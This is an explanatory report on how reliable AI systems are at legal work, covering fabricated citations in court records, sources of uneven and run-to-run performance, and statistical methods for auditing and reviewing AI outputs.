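Recorded cases fell from quarter to quarter in 2026, but the most recent figures will probably rise because courts' decisions reach the database late. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline. As evidence of the delay, the database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, but it then held only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

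The count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes how hard it is to prove even that AI has increased the number of cases. If courts catch half of all fabrications, the third quarter's 376 decisions could come from about 75,000 AI-assisted filings with fabrications in 1% of them, or from about 750,000 with fabrications in 0.1%.

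AI use is probably growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If cases are really falling while use grows, the rate of detected fabrications must be falling faster than the count. Better models could explain that, but so could more careful checking or errors that are harder to spot.

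Whether a fabrication gets recorded also depends on who reads the filing. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes two New York cases in which the opposing lawyers discovered the false citations and told the court. An invented case is easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing. But a letter that needlessly concedes a point looks like an ordinary letter, and a nondisclosure agreement that omits a protection may never reach a court. Hicks counts arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's mistakes, but a database of sanctions and warnings cannot record them.

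An audit can find such errors. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4%, they found major defects that should have prevented the judgment. Another 10% called for a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the collector should have corrected before judgment. Nobody had objected, and only 6% of defendants in that court's debt cases respond. These were not AI errors, but the same method would work for AI-assisted filings. An auditor would check every filing in a sample that includes ones nobody has complained about.

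### Comparing the trials with the court records

Both the trials and the court records show that some fabrications survive human review, even when the tool retrieves real sources. They can't be used to compare how often this happens, because the trials counted errors in all the submitted work, while the database contains only those that a court noticed. The trials also used law students, most of them with some training in the tools, while most of the American entries in the database involve people without a lawyer. The court cases involve many models over several years, whereas each trial tested one or two models that their makers have since replaced.

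The records are also a poor guide to which tool is safer. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers named a tool. About 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mentioned a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead because it makes more mistakes or because more lawyers use it. Schwarcz and colleagues could compare their two tools fairly because they assigned the tools to students at random and gave everyone the same six assignments.

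## Why performance differs between tasks and between runs

The simplest explanation for uneven quality is that a model does better with material that appeared more often in its training data. Thousands of web pages explain what a non-compete clause is, but only a few may cover a state court's ruling on whether such a clause binds a sales manager, and none contain the manager's own contract. Several other causes contribute, and some of them affect variation between runs more than variation between tasks.

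### Common and rare material

Developers rarely disclose their models' training data, so researchers can seldom count how often a fact appears in it. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) used a family of small models whose entire training set, about 97 million documents, is public. They sorted questions by the number of training documents that contained the answer. The larger models were more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in over 50 documents as when it appeared in five or fewer. The smallest models got almost nothing right, however often the answer appeared. Common facts may also be easier to learn for other reasons, so repetition may not account for the whole difference.

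The legal evidence is less direct. *Large Legal Fictions* found that models gave false answers much less often about the most prominent tenth of Supreme Court cases. *Place Matters* (2025) found that models invented law at different rates for three English-speaking places. Its researchers suspect that larger jurisdictions make up more of the training data, but they had no access to that data. Frequency in the training data would also explain why models did so much worse on recent immigration policies than on established law.

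If frequency is the cause, explanations should be best on old, widely discussed doctrine, and precedent search without tools should be worst for small states and new rulings. Drafting should be mixed, because standard clauses are common but the client's facts have to come from the prompt. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that even larger models recall rare facts much less well than common ones.

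### Why models guess

Gaps in a model's knowledge would do less harm if its answers made them clear. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why answers often don't.

The first source of variation is pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the statistics of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. Any language model can serve as a judge if we count statements as true when the model gives them a probability above a certain threshold. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a judge. A model can learn to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so it can't judge one that wasn't in its training text.

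To estimate how many such facts are missing, they use a method of Alan Turing's. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is an estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This doesn't mean that it forgets the facts it saw once. It could memorise them all and still face many questions about people whose birthdays it never saw. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

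error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of facts seen once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. With *s* at 20% and *δ* at zero, the bound is about 18% for 100 million examples but only 8% for one million.

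A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" whenever it was unsure, but its output would then no longer match the statistics of its training text, and *δ* would be large. Developers train models further after pretraining, so hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product.

The second reason is how developers test those finished models. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.3 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed were graded this way. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right. Right-or-wrong grading also gives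 no credit for a clarifying question, which may be one reason models in the Singapore test so often failed to ask for missing facts.

Guessing should do the most harm in precedent search, because a model can't work out the name and page number of a case from general principles. It can work out much of an explanation that way. In a draft, the risk is in particulars such as dates, sums and citations.

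*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested guessing on 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to pick that case's ruling from a list. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar ruling from another case, so the right choice was "none of these". Six generative models still chose a ruling in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also wrongly chose "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct option. Every generative model made that mistake less than 8% of the time. The generative models ran with little or no reasoning, so higher reasoning settings might improve their results. The test measures how readily models guess, but it can't show that benchmark grading taught them to.

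### Answers that software can check

In training, a developer can automatically reward a model for a correct sum or a program that passes its tests. It is much harder to reward it for a legal letter that protects the client's position. If training favours what software can check, models should do well on short legal questions with fixed answers and badly on drafting.

*Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how this could happen. Training has a limited capacity to change a model, and Shu and Wei prove that concentrating the changes on some abilities makes progress uneven. They don't test whether checkable tasks receive the larger share of the changes.

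The legal scores only partly fit this explanation. Models now do well on the short answers in LegalBench, but checkability can't be the main reason for two results in PLawBench. Models were worst at citing statutes, which software could easily check, and drafting improved more than any other type of task between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

### Exact answers, missing context and length

An explanation can be worded well in many ways, but a search for the controlling precedent may have only one right result, so the same amount of variation in a model's output will do more damage to the search. A draft can vary in some respects but not in others. Hundreds of different letters could work for the sales manager, but all of them must say that the restriction lasts one year.

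Drafting is also the task that depends most on context a professional would have. A colleague in the firm might know that the manager's new employer would do almost anything to avoid a lawsuit, and would write a milder letter. A model without that fact has to guess, and its guess may change from run to run, so a missing fact can make performance erratic as well as poor. Supplying the context doesn't always solve the problem. In the Singapore test, models often made errors even after asking about every missing fact.

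A model has more chances to make small errors in a long document. It also builds on what it has already written, so an early mistake may carry into later paragraphs. Contracts and complaints should therefore be more prone to errors than short explanations. But errors in legal research and complete assignments were concentrated in certain tasks, so multiplying a fixed error rate by the number of steps exaggerates the effect of length.

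### Gans's model of uneven competence

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to explain how AI can perform well on average but still fail in ways users can't foresee. Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together, and the correct answer to each is a number. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a kind of random path in which the difference between the answers to two tasks has a variance equal to the distance between them. Neighbouring tasks therefore tend to have similar answers, but even a small step can change the answer.

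The AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of λ points per unit of length, so the average gap between points is 1/λ. For a task in a gap, it draws a straight line between the answers at the two ends, which gives the best available estimate. If the task lies at distances *a* and *b* from the ends, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*). This error is zero at the ends and largest in the middle, and its average over the gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

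Long gaps contain more tasks than short ones. Gans compares the AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres over the crossing. With randomly scattered points, the average task lies in a gap of length 2/λ, twice the average gap. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what a benchmark with one question per gap would measure.

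Using the AI on a task is worth 1 − (squared error)/*q*, where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, and not using it is worth zero. Tolerance is low when mistakes do serious harm or are hard to check. A user who can't see the gaps should adopt the AI only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ).

For example, let λ be 1 and *q* be 0.25. The average error is 0.33, so a user who relies on the AI for everything loses 0.33 per task on average. Yet the error is within the tolerance on about half of the tasks. A user who could identify those tasks and used the AI only for them would gain 0.26 per task on average. If the developer doubles λ, the average error falls to 0.17 and using the AI for everything becomes worthwhile. Even then, the error exceeds the tolerance on about 22% of tasks, and the user doesn't know which ones.

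A denser set of known points has shorter gaps between them, but the relative lengths of the gaps are just as uneven. Spacing the same number of points evenly would halve the average error. Developers should therefore put new knowledge in the middle of the longest gap, but on a benchmark with one question per gap, they gain the same score for filling any gap. Users can also learn from experience where an AI is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

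The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions, and Gans doesn't fit it to data from real systems. In the model, added knowledge never makes the AI worse at any task, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored lower on legal research than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The AI in the model also always gives the same answer to the same task, so the model can explain consistent failures on unexpected tasks, but not why an AI fails at a task on one run and succeeds on another.

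### A puzzle solver that fails on easy puzzles

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a small language model with such a gap. The model was trained only on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote out a million random starting boards with their move-by-move solutions and trained the model to predict the next move.

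The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. But it failed on a board one move from completion, and it made several moves on an already solved board instead of stopping. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%, so a user would not have been able to spot these errors from its confidence.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million would probably contain none. People find these boards easy because few moves remain, but they are unfamiliar to the model. Something similar may happen when a client wants to file a lawsuit he has no right to bring. Court records don't include the complaints that lawyers advised against filing, so a model may have seen few examples in which the right response is not to draft one. Nobody has tested whether this explains the poor drafts for plaintiffs in PLawBench.

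### The two-layer experiment

Gaps in training data may not be the only source of such failures. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) tested this with a game simple enough that the correct answer to every input is known. In each round, a network sees four records, each putting a weight into one of five slots. The first layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot, and the second is to predict what kind of board will come next.

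The total in slot 1 makes a board low, neutral or high. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the next board has a 50% chance of being low and a 25% chance of being high. When it is on, those two chances are reversed. A good prediction therefore requires knowing the current total and remembering earlier boards.

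Tsiokos trained small networks, of about 40,000 parameters each, only to make the predictions. Their average error was tiny, far below his limit, but their worst predictions on specially constructed histories were as far off as if the network had the switch in the wrong position.

He then trained simple classifiers called probes to read the slot totals from the networks' internal numbers. The probes recovered the slot 1 total, which the prediction requires, on 97% to 98% of boards. For the other four slots, they succeeded on only 5% to 10%, less often than before the networks were trained. The networks had kept the part of the first layer that helped with the second, and even that part was inexact. In a later set of three networks, 433 of the 473 boards placed in the wrong category had totals at or right beside a cutoff, although such boards make up less than 4% of all possible boards.

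Other experiments changed one thing at a time while keeping the training data the same. Tsiokos trained some networks to output the slot totals as well, but at first the part that made the predictions didn't receive those totals. When he connected it to them, the number of misread boards fell by a factor of 1.3 to 17, depending on the network and the type of connection. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks that received the exact totals as separate on-off signals misread at most 2 boards, while those that received them as ordinary numbers misread between 10 and 317. Further training could also damage a skill. A component that added up every slot correctly lost its perfect accuracy after a single update aimed only at improving predictions.

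To find out how much these misreadings explain, Tsiokos examined 162 selected histories and found 42 with errors above his limit. In 20, the network had misread the current board, and in 3 it had failed to carry past information forward correctly. He couldn't explain the other 19, or 45%. Because he selected the histories, these shares don't describe failures in ordinary use. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model, and he trained only three for each condition. Still, the experiment shows that a network can contain the right information and fail to use it. A model that is given the contract and still writes "two years" in the letter may be failing this way.

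### Different answers at temperature zero

An identical prompt can produce different answers even at temperature zero. This separate kind of variation starts with rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

The same request can give different results depending on how many other requests the server is handling. The software groups requests from different users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the resulting changes look random. Many accounts instead blame chips that add numbers in whatever order their parallel parts finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects this explanation because the same multiplication on the same data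 gives identical results every time. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and other users' requests can also affect which parts process it (*DiFR*, 2025).

In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the tokens a small model chose when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The choice changed at 62 of 32,640 steps. All 62 were near ties, with the odds between the top two tokens closer than about 51 to 49.

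A change in one token can alter the rest of a text. If 0.2% of token choices change, a 400-token answer has a 55% chance of containing at least one change. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test on maths problems, 53.8% of whole answers differed between the two conditions.

Thinking Machines Lab asked one model 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman, and it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". This first difference was harmless because both are correct, but a near tie between "enforceable" and "unenforceable" could reverse the meaning of an answer.

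Software can remove this source of variation by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With such software, all 1,000 texts were identical, though a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in a widely available program for running models. But if a model is almost equally likely to reach either of two conclusions about a clause, the software makes it reach the same one each time without making that conclusion more likely to be right. A small change of wording could still reverse it.

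### What better models, retrieval and tools remove

Some failures disappear completely in better models. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spells the word out and counts correctly. Reasoning helps less when the model is missing a fact, because it can't work out a case name it doesn't know.

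Retrieval helps with rare and recent facts, but training still matters. When Gu and colleagues gave their larger models a passage containing the answer, accuracy on questions from Google searches rose from 22–28% to 48–53%. The models were still more accurate on answers that were common in training, and irrelevant passages made them less accurate. In legal research, Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, also did far better with tools but still failed most questions. With retrieval, the main difficulty is choosing the right legal authority and reading it correctly, rather than remembering it.

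A second system can catch some guesses. Demir accepted a generative model's answer only when a decision model chose the same option, and left the questions on which they disagreed for a person to review. This halved the number of wrong citations. Newer models alone have helped less dependably. Demir cites a study in which the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

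Missing context will remain a problem however good the models become, unless the models prompt users for it or have access to the firm's files, because legal databases don't record what a client forgot to mention. Near ties between answers will also remain where the law is unsettled, because more training data can make a model better at describing both sides but may not supply a single correct answer.

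## What stable and erratic performance mean for audits and deployment

Systems A and B both average 80%, but A always fails the same two questions in ten, while B can fail any question on any attempt. The law firm therefore has to look for each system's errors differently.

If the firm tests A once against known answers, it can list the tasks A fails and give those to lawyers. Running A again never reveals an error, so the firm needs an outside reference, such as a lawyer's own research. The firm can't make such a list for B, but running B again exposes many of its errors, because two runs on the same question disagree 32% of the time.

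The firm could send those 32% of questions to a lawyer and accept B's answers to the rest. Both runs are wrong on 4% of questions, so at most 4% would end with an undetected error, compared with 20% after a single run. The firm could instead run B three times and accept the majority answer, which would be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Voting needs no lawyer, but it leaves more than twice as many errors.

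An outside reference can also be wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work for financial firms and later found a mistake in the answer key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, and a third had looked perfect because its answer matched the mistake. The automated checks missed the error, and Ahuja noticed it only because the result looked implausible.

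### When agreement is misleading

The figures for B assume that errors on repeated runs are independent. They usually aren't, because some questions are harder than others. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as the number of runs grows, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions, and on each run it has a 90% chance of being right on eight of every ten questions but only a 40% chance on the other two. It averages 80%, like B. Taking the majority answer from three runs raises that to 85%, but using thousands of runs brings it back to 80%, because the majority is then almost always wrong on the two hard questions. Voting works better when wrong answers are spread across many options, since the correct answer can then win with less than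 half the votes.

Some errors don't vary between runs. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in all 16 attempts. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors resembled A's. A method that measures disagreement between runs was no better than chance at finding self-consistent errors, which was almost inevitable because the researchers had selected errors without disagreement. More informatively, methods based on a model's stated confidence or its internal activity also did worse on these errors. The models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

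A different model can catch some of these consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong in the same way. But different models can also share a misconception. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two results are compatible because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama got right, while the 87% covers only models that were wrong and had just three wrong options to choose from.

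A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average of 75%, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. A firm that knows which model is best should use that model alone. Otherwise, it would do better with the vote than with a model picked at random.

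*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. A firm that wants a second model as a checker should therefore choose one from another developer, but it still should not assume that the two models' errors are independent. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of memos and the checker misses 10% of errors overall. Multiplying the two rates gives an undetected error in 1% of memos. If the checker shares the flaws behind those errors, it could miss them all, and the rate would stay at 10%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a review of how established engineering methods apply to AI, warns against multiplying rates this way without evidence of independence.

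Voting also requires answers that can be compared. In Ahuja's tests, repeated runs agreed on 99% of items when the models extracted fixed fields from a document, but on only 53% when the models compared several documents. Ahuja gave no figure for summaries, because two runs never produce the same prose and any cut-off for "similar enough" would have been arbitrary.

Drafts have the same problem. If the lawyer in the non-compete dispute generates five letters, there will be no majority version to choose. She can still compare details such as the length of the restriction, the dates and the sums, and a letter with "two years" will stand out if the other four agree on a different length. A needless concession is harder to find this way, because each letter may word it differently. If all five letters leave out the same argument, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

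### Dividing 500 checks among 10,000 outputs

Repetition can't replace human review, so the firm has to decide where to use its reviewers' time. Suppose its AI system produces 10,000 outputs a year, and lawyers can grade 500 of them on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Type of output | Number | Standard deviation | Number × standard deviation | Checks in proportion to volume | Best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
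| Explanations | 6,000 | 10 | 60,000 | 300 | 200 |
| Drafts | 3,000 | 20 | 60,000 | 150 | 200 |
| Research memos | 1,000 | 30 | 30,000 | 50 | 100 |

The best way to estimate the average quality of all 10,000 outputs is Neyman allocation, which divides the sample between task types in proportion to each type's number of outputs multiplied by the standard deviation of their quality. A few explanations represent the rest well because they are all of similar quality, but memos vary more, so it takes a larger sample to estimate their average equally well.

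The variance of the estimated average is the sum, over the three types, of (share of outputs × standard deviation)² divided by the number of checks for that type. The best split gives 36/200 + 36/200 + 9/100 = 0.45, and the proportional split gives 36/300 + 36/150 + 9/50 = 0.54, so the standard errors are 0.67 and 0.73 points. The firm would need 600 checks under the proportional split to match the precision of 500 under the best split. The estimate for memos improves more, with its standard error falling from 4.2 points to 3.

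This calculation assumes that every check takes the same time. Suppose instead that an explanation takes 10 minutes to check, a draft 40 and a memo 90. The rule then divides each type's product by the square root of its checking time, and the best split is again in proportion to volume. Splitting the 500 checks into 200, 200 and 100 would take about 317 hours. In the same time, the firm could do about 700 checks in proportion to volume and reduce the standard error to 0.62. A firm should therefore measure how long checks take before it decides to concentrate on the most variable work.

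It also has to estimate the standard deviations, for example from a pilot of 30 outputs of each type. The 20 points assumed for drafts is realistic. When Manrique and colleagues scored the models' written answers on Colombian law for factual correctness, every model's scores had a standard deviation of 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale.

An audit should sample real outputs at random. Easier tests can rank models correctly but make them look too good. On the Colombian questions, models ranked nearly the same on multiple-choice and written answers, but the best score was 90.5% on multiple choice and 45% for the correctness of written answers. A firm could use multiple-choice questions to choose a model, but not to decide whether the model's memos need review.

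The firm can't tell from one grade per output whether a failure is stable. It can find out with little extra work by running only the failed tasks again, perhaps five times each. If all five new runs fail, the task belongs on the list of tasks to withhold. A system like B would fail all five only about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵). Grading the new runs is quicker than grading the first, because the lawyer has already worked out the right answer.

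### Rare, severe errors

A sample that estimates the average well may miss the errors that matter most. If 1% of memos contain an invented case, a sample of 100 memos has a 37% chance of including none of those memos. Even if the sample includes one, the average score hardly changes.

When a sample contains no such errors, it can still be used to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *q*, the chance that *n* independently sampled outputs are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 1% and *n* at 300, that chance is 4.9%, so about 300 clean outputs support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The number of clean outputs needed at that confidence level is roughly 3/*q*, so 100 clean memos support only a rate below 3%.

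The 300 have to come from one category. If the firm pools 180 explanations, 90 drafts and 30 memos and finds no severe errors, it has good evidence about the mixture but very little about memos, because 30 clean memos are consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%.

If one of the 300 memos is bad, the firm can no longer rule out a failure rate of 1.5%. A plan that allows for one failure needs 473 samples to support the same 1% limit. If reviewers notice only 80% of severe errors, even a plan that allows for none needs about 375 samples instead of 300.

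Clustered failures weaken the evidence further, since 300 memos about the same few legal questions provide less information than 300 about different ones. Pan and colleagues show the effect in California's records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode during tests. Waymo's monthly counts of these events varied about twice as much as they would have if the events were independent. After a correction for this, the company's apparent improvement could no longer be distinguished from no change.

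The firm would need about 3,000 clean memos to support a rate below 0.1%, three times as many as it produces in a year, so sampling can't give that assurance. Software can instead look up every cited case, which catches invented cases but not real ones that the memo misdescribes.

### Which work to review in full

Once the firm has a failure rate for each type of work, it can decide which types to review. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule for factories that receive parts from suppliers. Under certain conditions, the cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* calls this the all-or-none rule.

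Partial inspection is a mix of full review and no review. If checking an output costs *k*₁, an undetected error costs *k*₂, and the failure rate is *p*, then full review costs *k*₁ per output and no review costs *p* × *k*₂ on average. Reviewing half the outputs costs the average of the two, which can't be lower than both. Full review is worthwhile when *p* is above *k*₁/*k*₂.

| Type of output | Time to check | Cost of an undetected error | Review in full above | Clean samples needed to stop reviewing |
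|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 10 minutes | 2 hours | 8.3% | 35 |
| Drafts | 40 minutes | 20 hours | 3.3% | 89 |
| Research memos | 90 minutes | 150 hours | 1% | 299 |

The costs in the table are invented, but they show why one threshold for all work would be wrong. At a failure rate of 3%, explanations could go out unchecked, but memos would need full review. Explanations don't have to be flawless, since six failures in 200 samples would still put their failure rate below 6% with 95% confidence. The firm has to include harm to the client in the cost of an error, or it will set its thresholds too high.

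The rule assumes that review catches every error, that the failure rate is steady, and that reviewers can't tell good outputs from bad ones in advance. Because the failure rate may change, the firm should keep checking a small sample of the outputs it no longer reviews. If reviewers can tell which outputs are suspicious, reviewing only those may be cheaper than reviewing everything or nothing.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) also treats the length of a check as a choice. In its model, a reviewer needs 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one, and the chance of having missed it falls exponentially with time. An error takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it and 10 hours if it escapes. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is 5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%), which is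 about 12 minutes for a draft with a 10% chance of error and about 18 minutes for one with a 30% chance.

In both cases, 0.85% of drafts end up with an undetected error. When the AI improves, a reviewer who knows its error rate spends less time checking, which cancels the gain in quality. The finished work gets better only once the AI is good enough to need no checking. The exact cancellation depends on the assumed detection curve. In the model, making errors easier to find, for instance by having the system quote its source for every claim, improves the finished work even if the AI makes just as many mistakes.

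Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer is given the wrong error rate. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, and 30% of the briefs had an error. When the prompt gave the true rate, the model missed no errors. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the model checked seven fewer figures on average and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. Based on the times stated in the prompt, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The test covers one AI reviewer and isn't direct evidence about people, but it suggests that giving reviewers a single overall rate is risky. If explanations fail 1% of the time, drafts 5% and memos 20%, the overall rate for the 10,000 outputs is 4%, and a reviewer who relied on it would check the memos far too lightly.

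### Referral when the system is unsure

Some types of work will contain both safe and risky outputs. A system can refer the risky ones to a person if it gives a usable sign of which they are. Ahuja measured how much checking this saves when models have to cite sources and state their confidence, using a confidence threshold set on half the cases and applied to the other half. Reviewers would have had to check 49% of the outputs, and in 17 of 20 configurations fewer than 1% of all items remained wrong after review.

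Even when a system states no confidence, a reviewer can use the type of work to choose what to skip. Ahuja's figure of 100% review for such a system assumes that the reviewer has no basis for that choice. The models made no errors when extracting fixed fields, but they got about one item in five wrong when reconciling account balances. A firm that knew this could skip much of the checking.

Having the models check their own work reduced the reviewers' share to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain system and met the 1% limit in only 16 configurations. Ahuja presents this as the one setup that failed to hold the limit, but the setup that cited sources and stated confidence also failed in three configurations, so the two differ by only one. For summaries, stated confidence was almost useless for telling right from wrong, so the firm needs other signs, such as two runs disagreeing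 on a date or a sum.

Pan and colleagues argue that a system has behaved reliably when it recognises a gap in its reasoning and refers the question to a person. An audit should therefore not score a justified referral as a failure. It should still count referrals separately, because a system could avoid all mistakes by referring every question, which would save no time.

Referral also depends on having enough reviewers. In the mathematical model of *Queue & AI* (2026), each minute spent on one draft delays all the others in the queue, so the risk threshold for checking a draft rises when the queue is long. In a busy month, reviewers may therefore skip drafts they would have checked in a quiet one, unless the firm fixes the threshold in advance and provides the staff to apply it.

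### Predicting which tasks will fail

Ideally, the firm would know before running a task whether the system was likely to fail it. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, April 2026) tries to predict this for programming agents. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives every test-taker an ability θ and every problem a difficulty β. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). An agent with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a task of difficulty −1, and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

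The usual method can estimate a task's difficulty only from the results of agents that have tried it. Ge and colleagues instead predicted difficulty from the task's description, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. They also split an agent's ability into one number for the model and one for the scaffold, which let them make predictions for untested combinations of the two.

The predictions were scored by how often a randomly chosen success had received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On new tasks from four benchmarks, the best predictions scored 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for a baseline that used only each agent's average success rate. On whole benchmarks left out of the training data, the scores fell to about 0.70 and 0.74.

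These figures exaggerate how useful the method would be to a firm with a single agent. The baseline predicts that an agent has the same chance of success on every task, so it can beat guessing only because some agents are better than others. For one agent, it would score 0.5, the same as guessing. Differences between agents also account for part of the full method's score. The method also works best when it has the correct solution, which a lawyer with a new research question doesn't have. Scores were lower on all four benchmarks when the method had only the task description, though only slightly lower on one.

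The approach suits a system like A, whose failures are concentrated in particular tasks. It can't predict which tasks B will fail, because every task is equally difficult for B. Programming tasks also come with tests that determine whether an agent succeeded, and thousands of published results to learn from. A law firm would first have to build a similar record from its own audits. Until then, simple categories such as "state-court question" or "rule changed this year" are more practical predictors.

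### Retesting after an update

All of these thresholds depend on measurements of a particular system. Pan and colleagues say that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. The evidence no longer holds when the model, the prompts, the tools or the documents the system searches change, and the firm then has to retest the affected parts. Retesting matters because a newer model can be worse at a particular task, as GPT-6.1 Sol was at legal research.

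Suppose the firm runs the same 100 questions with known answers before and after each update. With a system like A, any changed result is a sign that the system has changed, and the firm can update its list. With a system like B, about 32 results would change even if the update did nothing, so the firm has to compare overall success rates instead. With 100 questions, the difference between two runs has a standard error of almost 6 points, so a fall from 80% to 70% could be chance. An erratic system is therefore harder to check and also takes more work to retest.

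Choosing informative tasks reduces the number needed. Ge and colleagues started with an estimate based on the new agent's model and scaffold, then picked tasks it had a nearly even chance of completing, since easy and impossible tasks provide little information. Their initial estimate was as accurate as one from testing the agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks. By 40 tasks, the advantage had disappeared. This kind of test measures overall ability, so it doesn't replace the list of tasks that a stable system fails or the 300 clean samples for severe errors.

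### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act directly regulates consistency only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15*, published on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Makers must state in the instructions the levels of accuracy and the measures used. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, which makers may achieve through backups.

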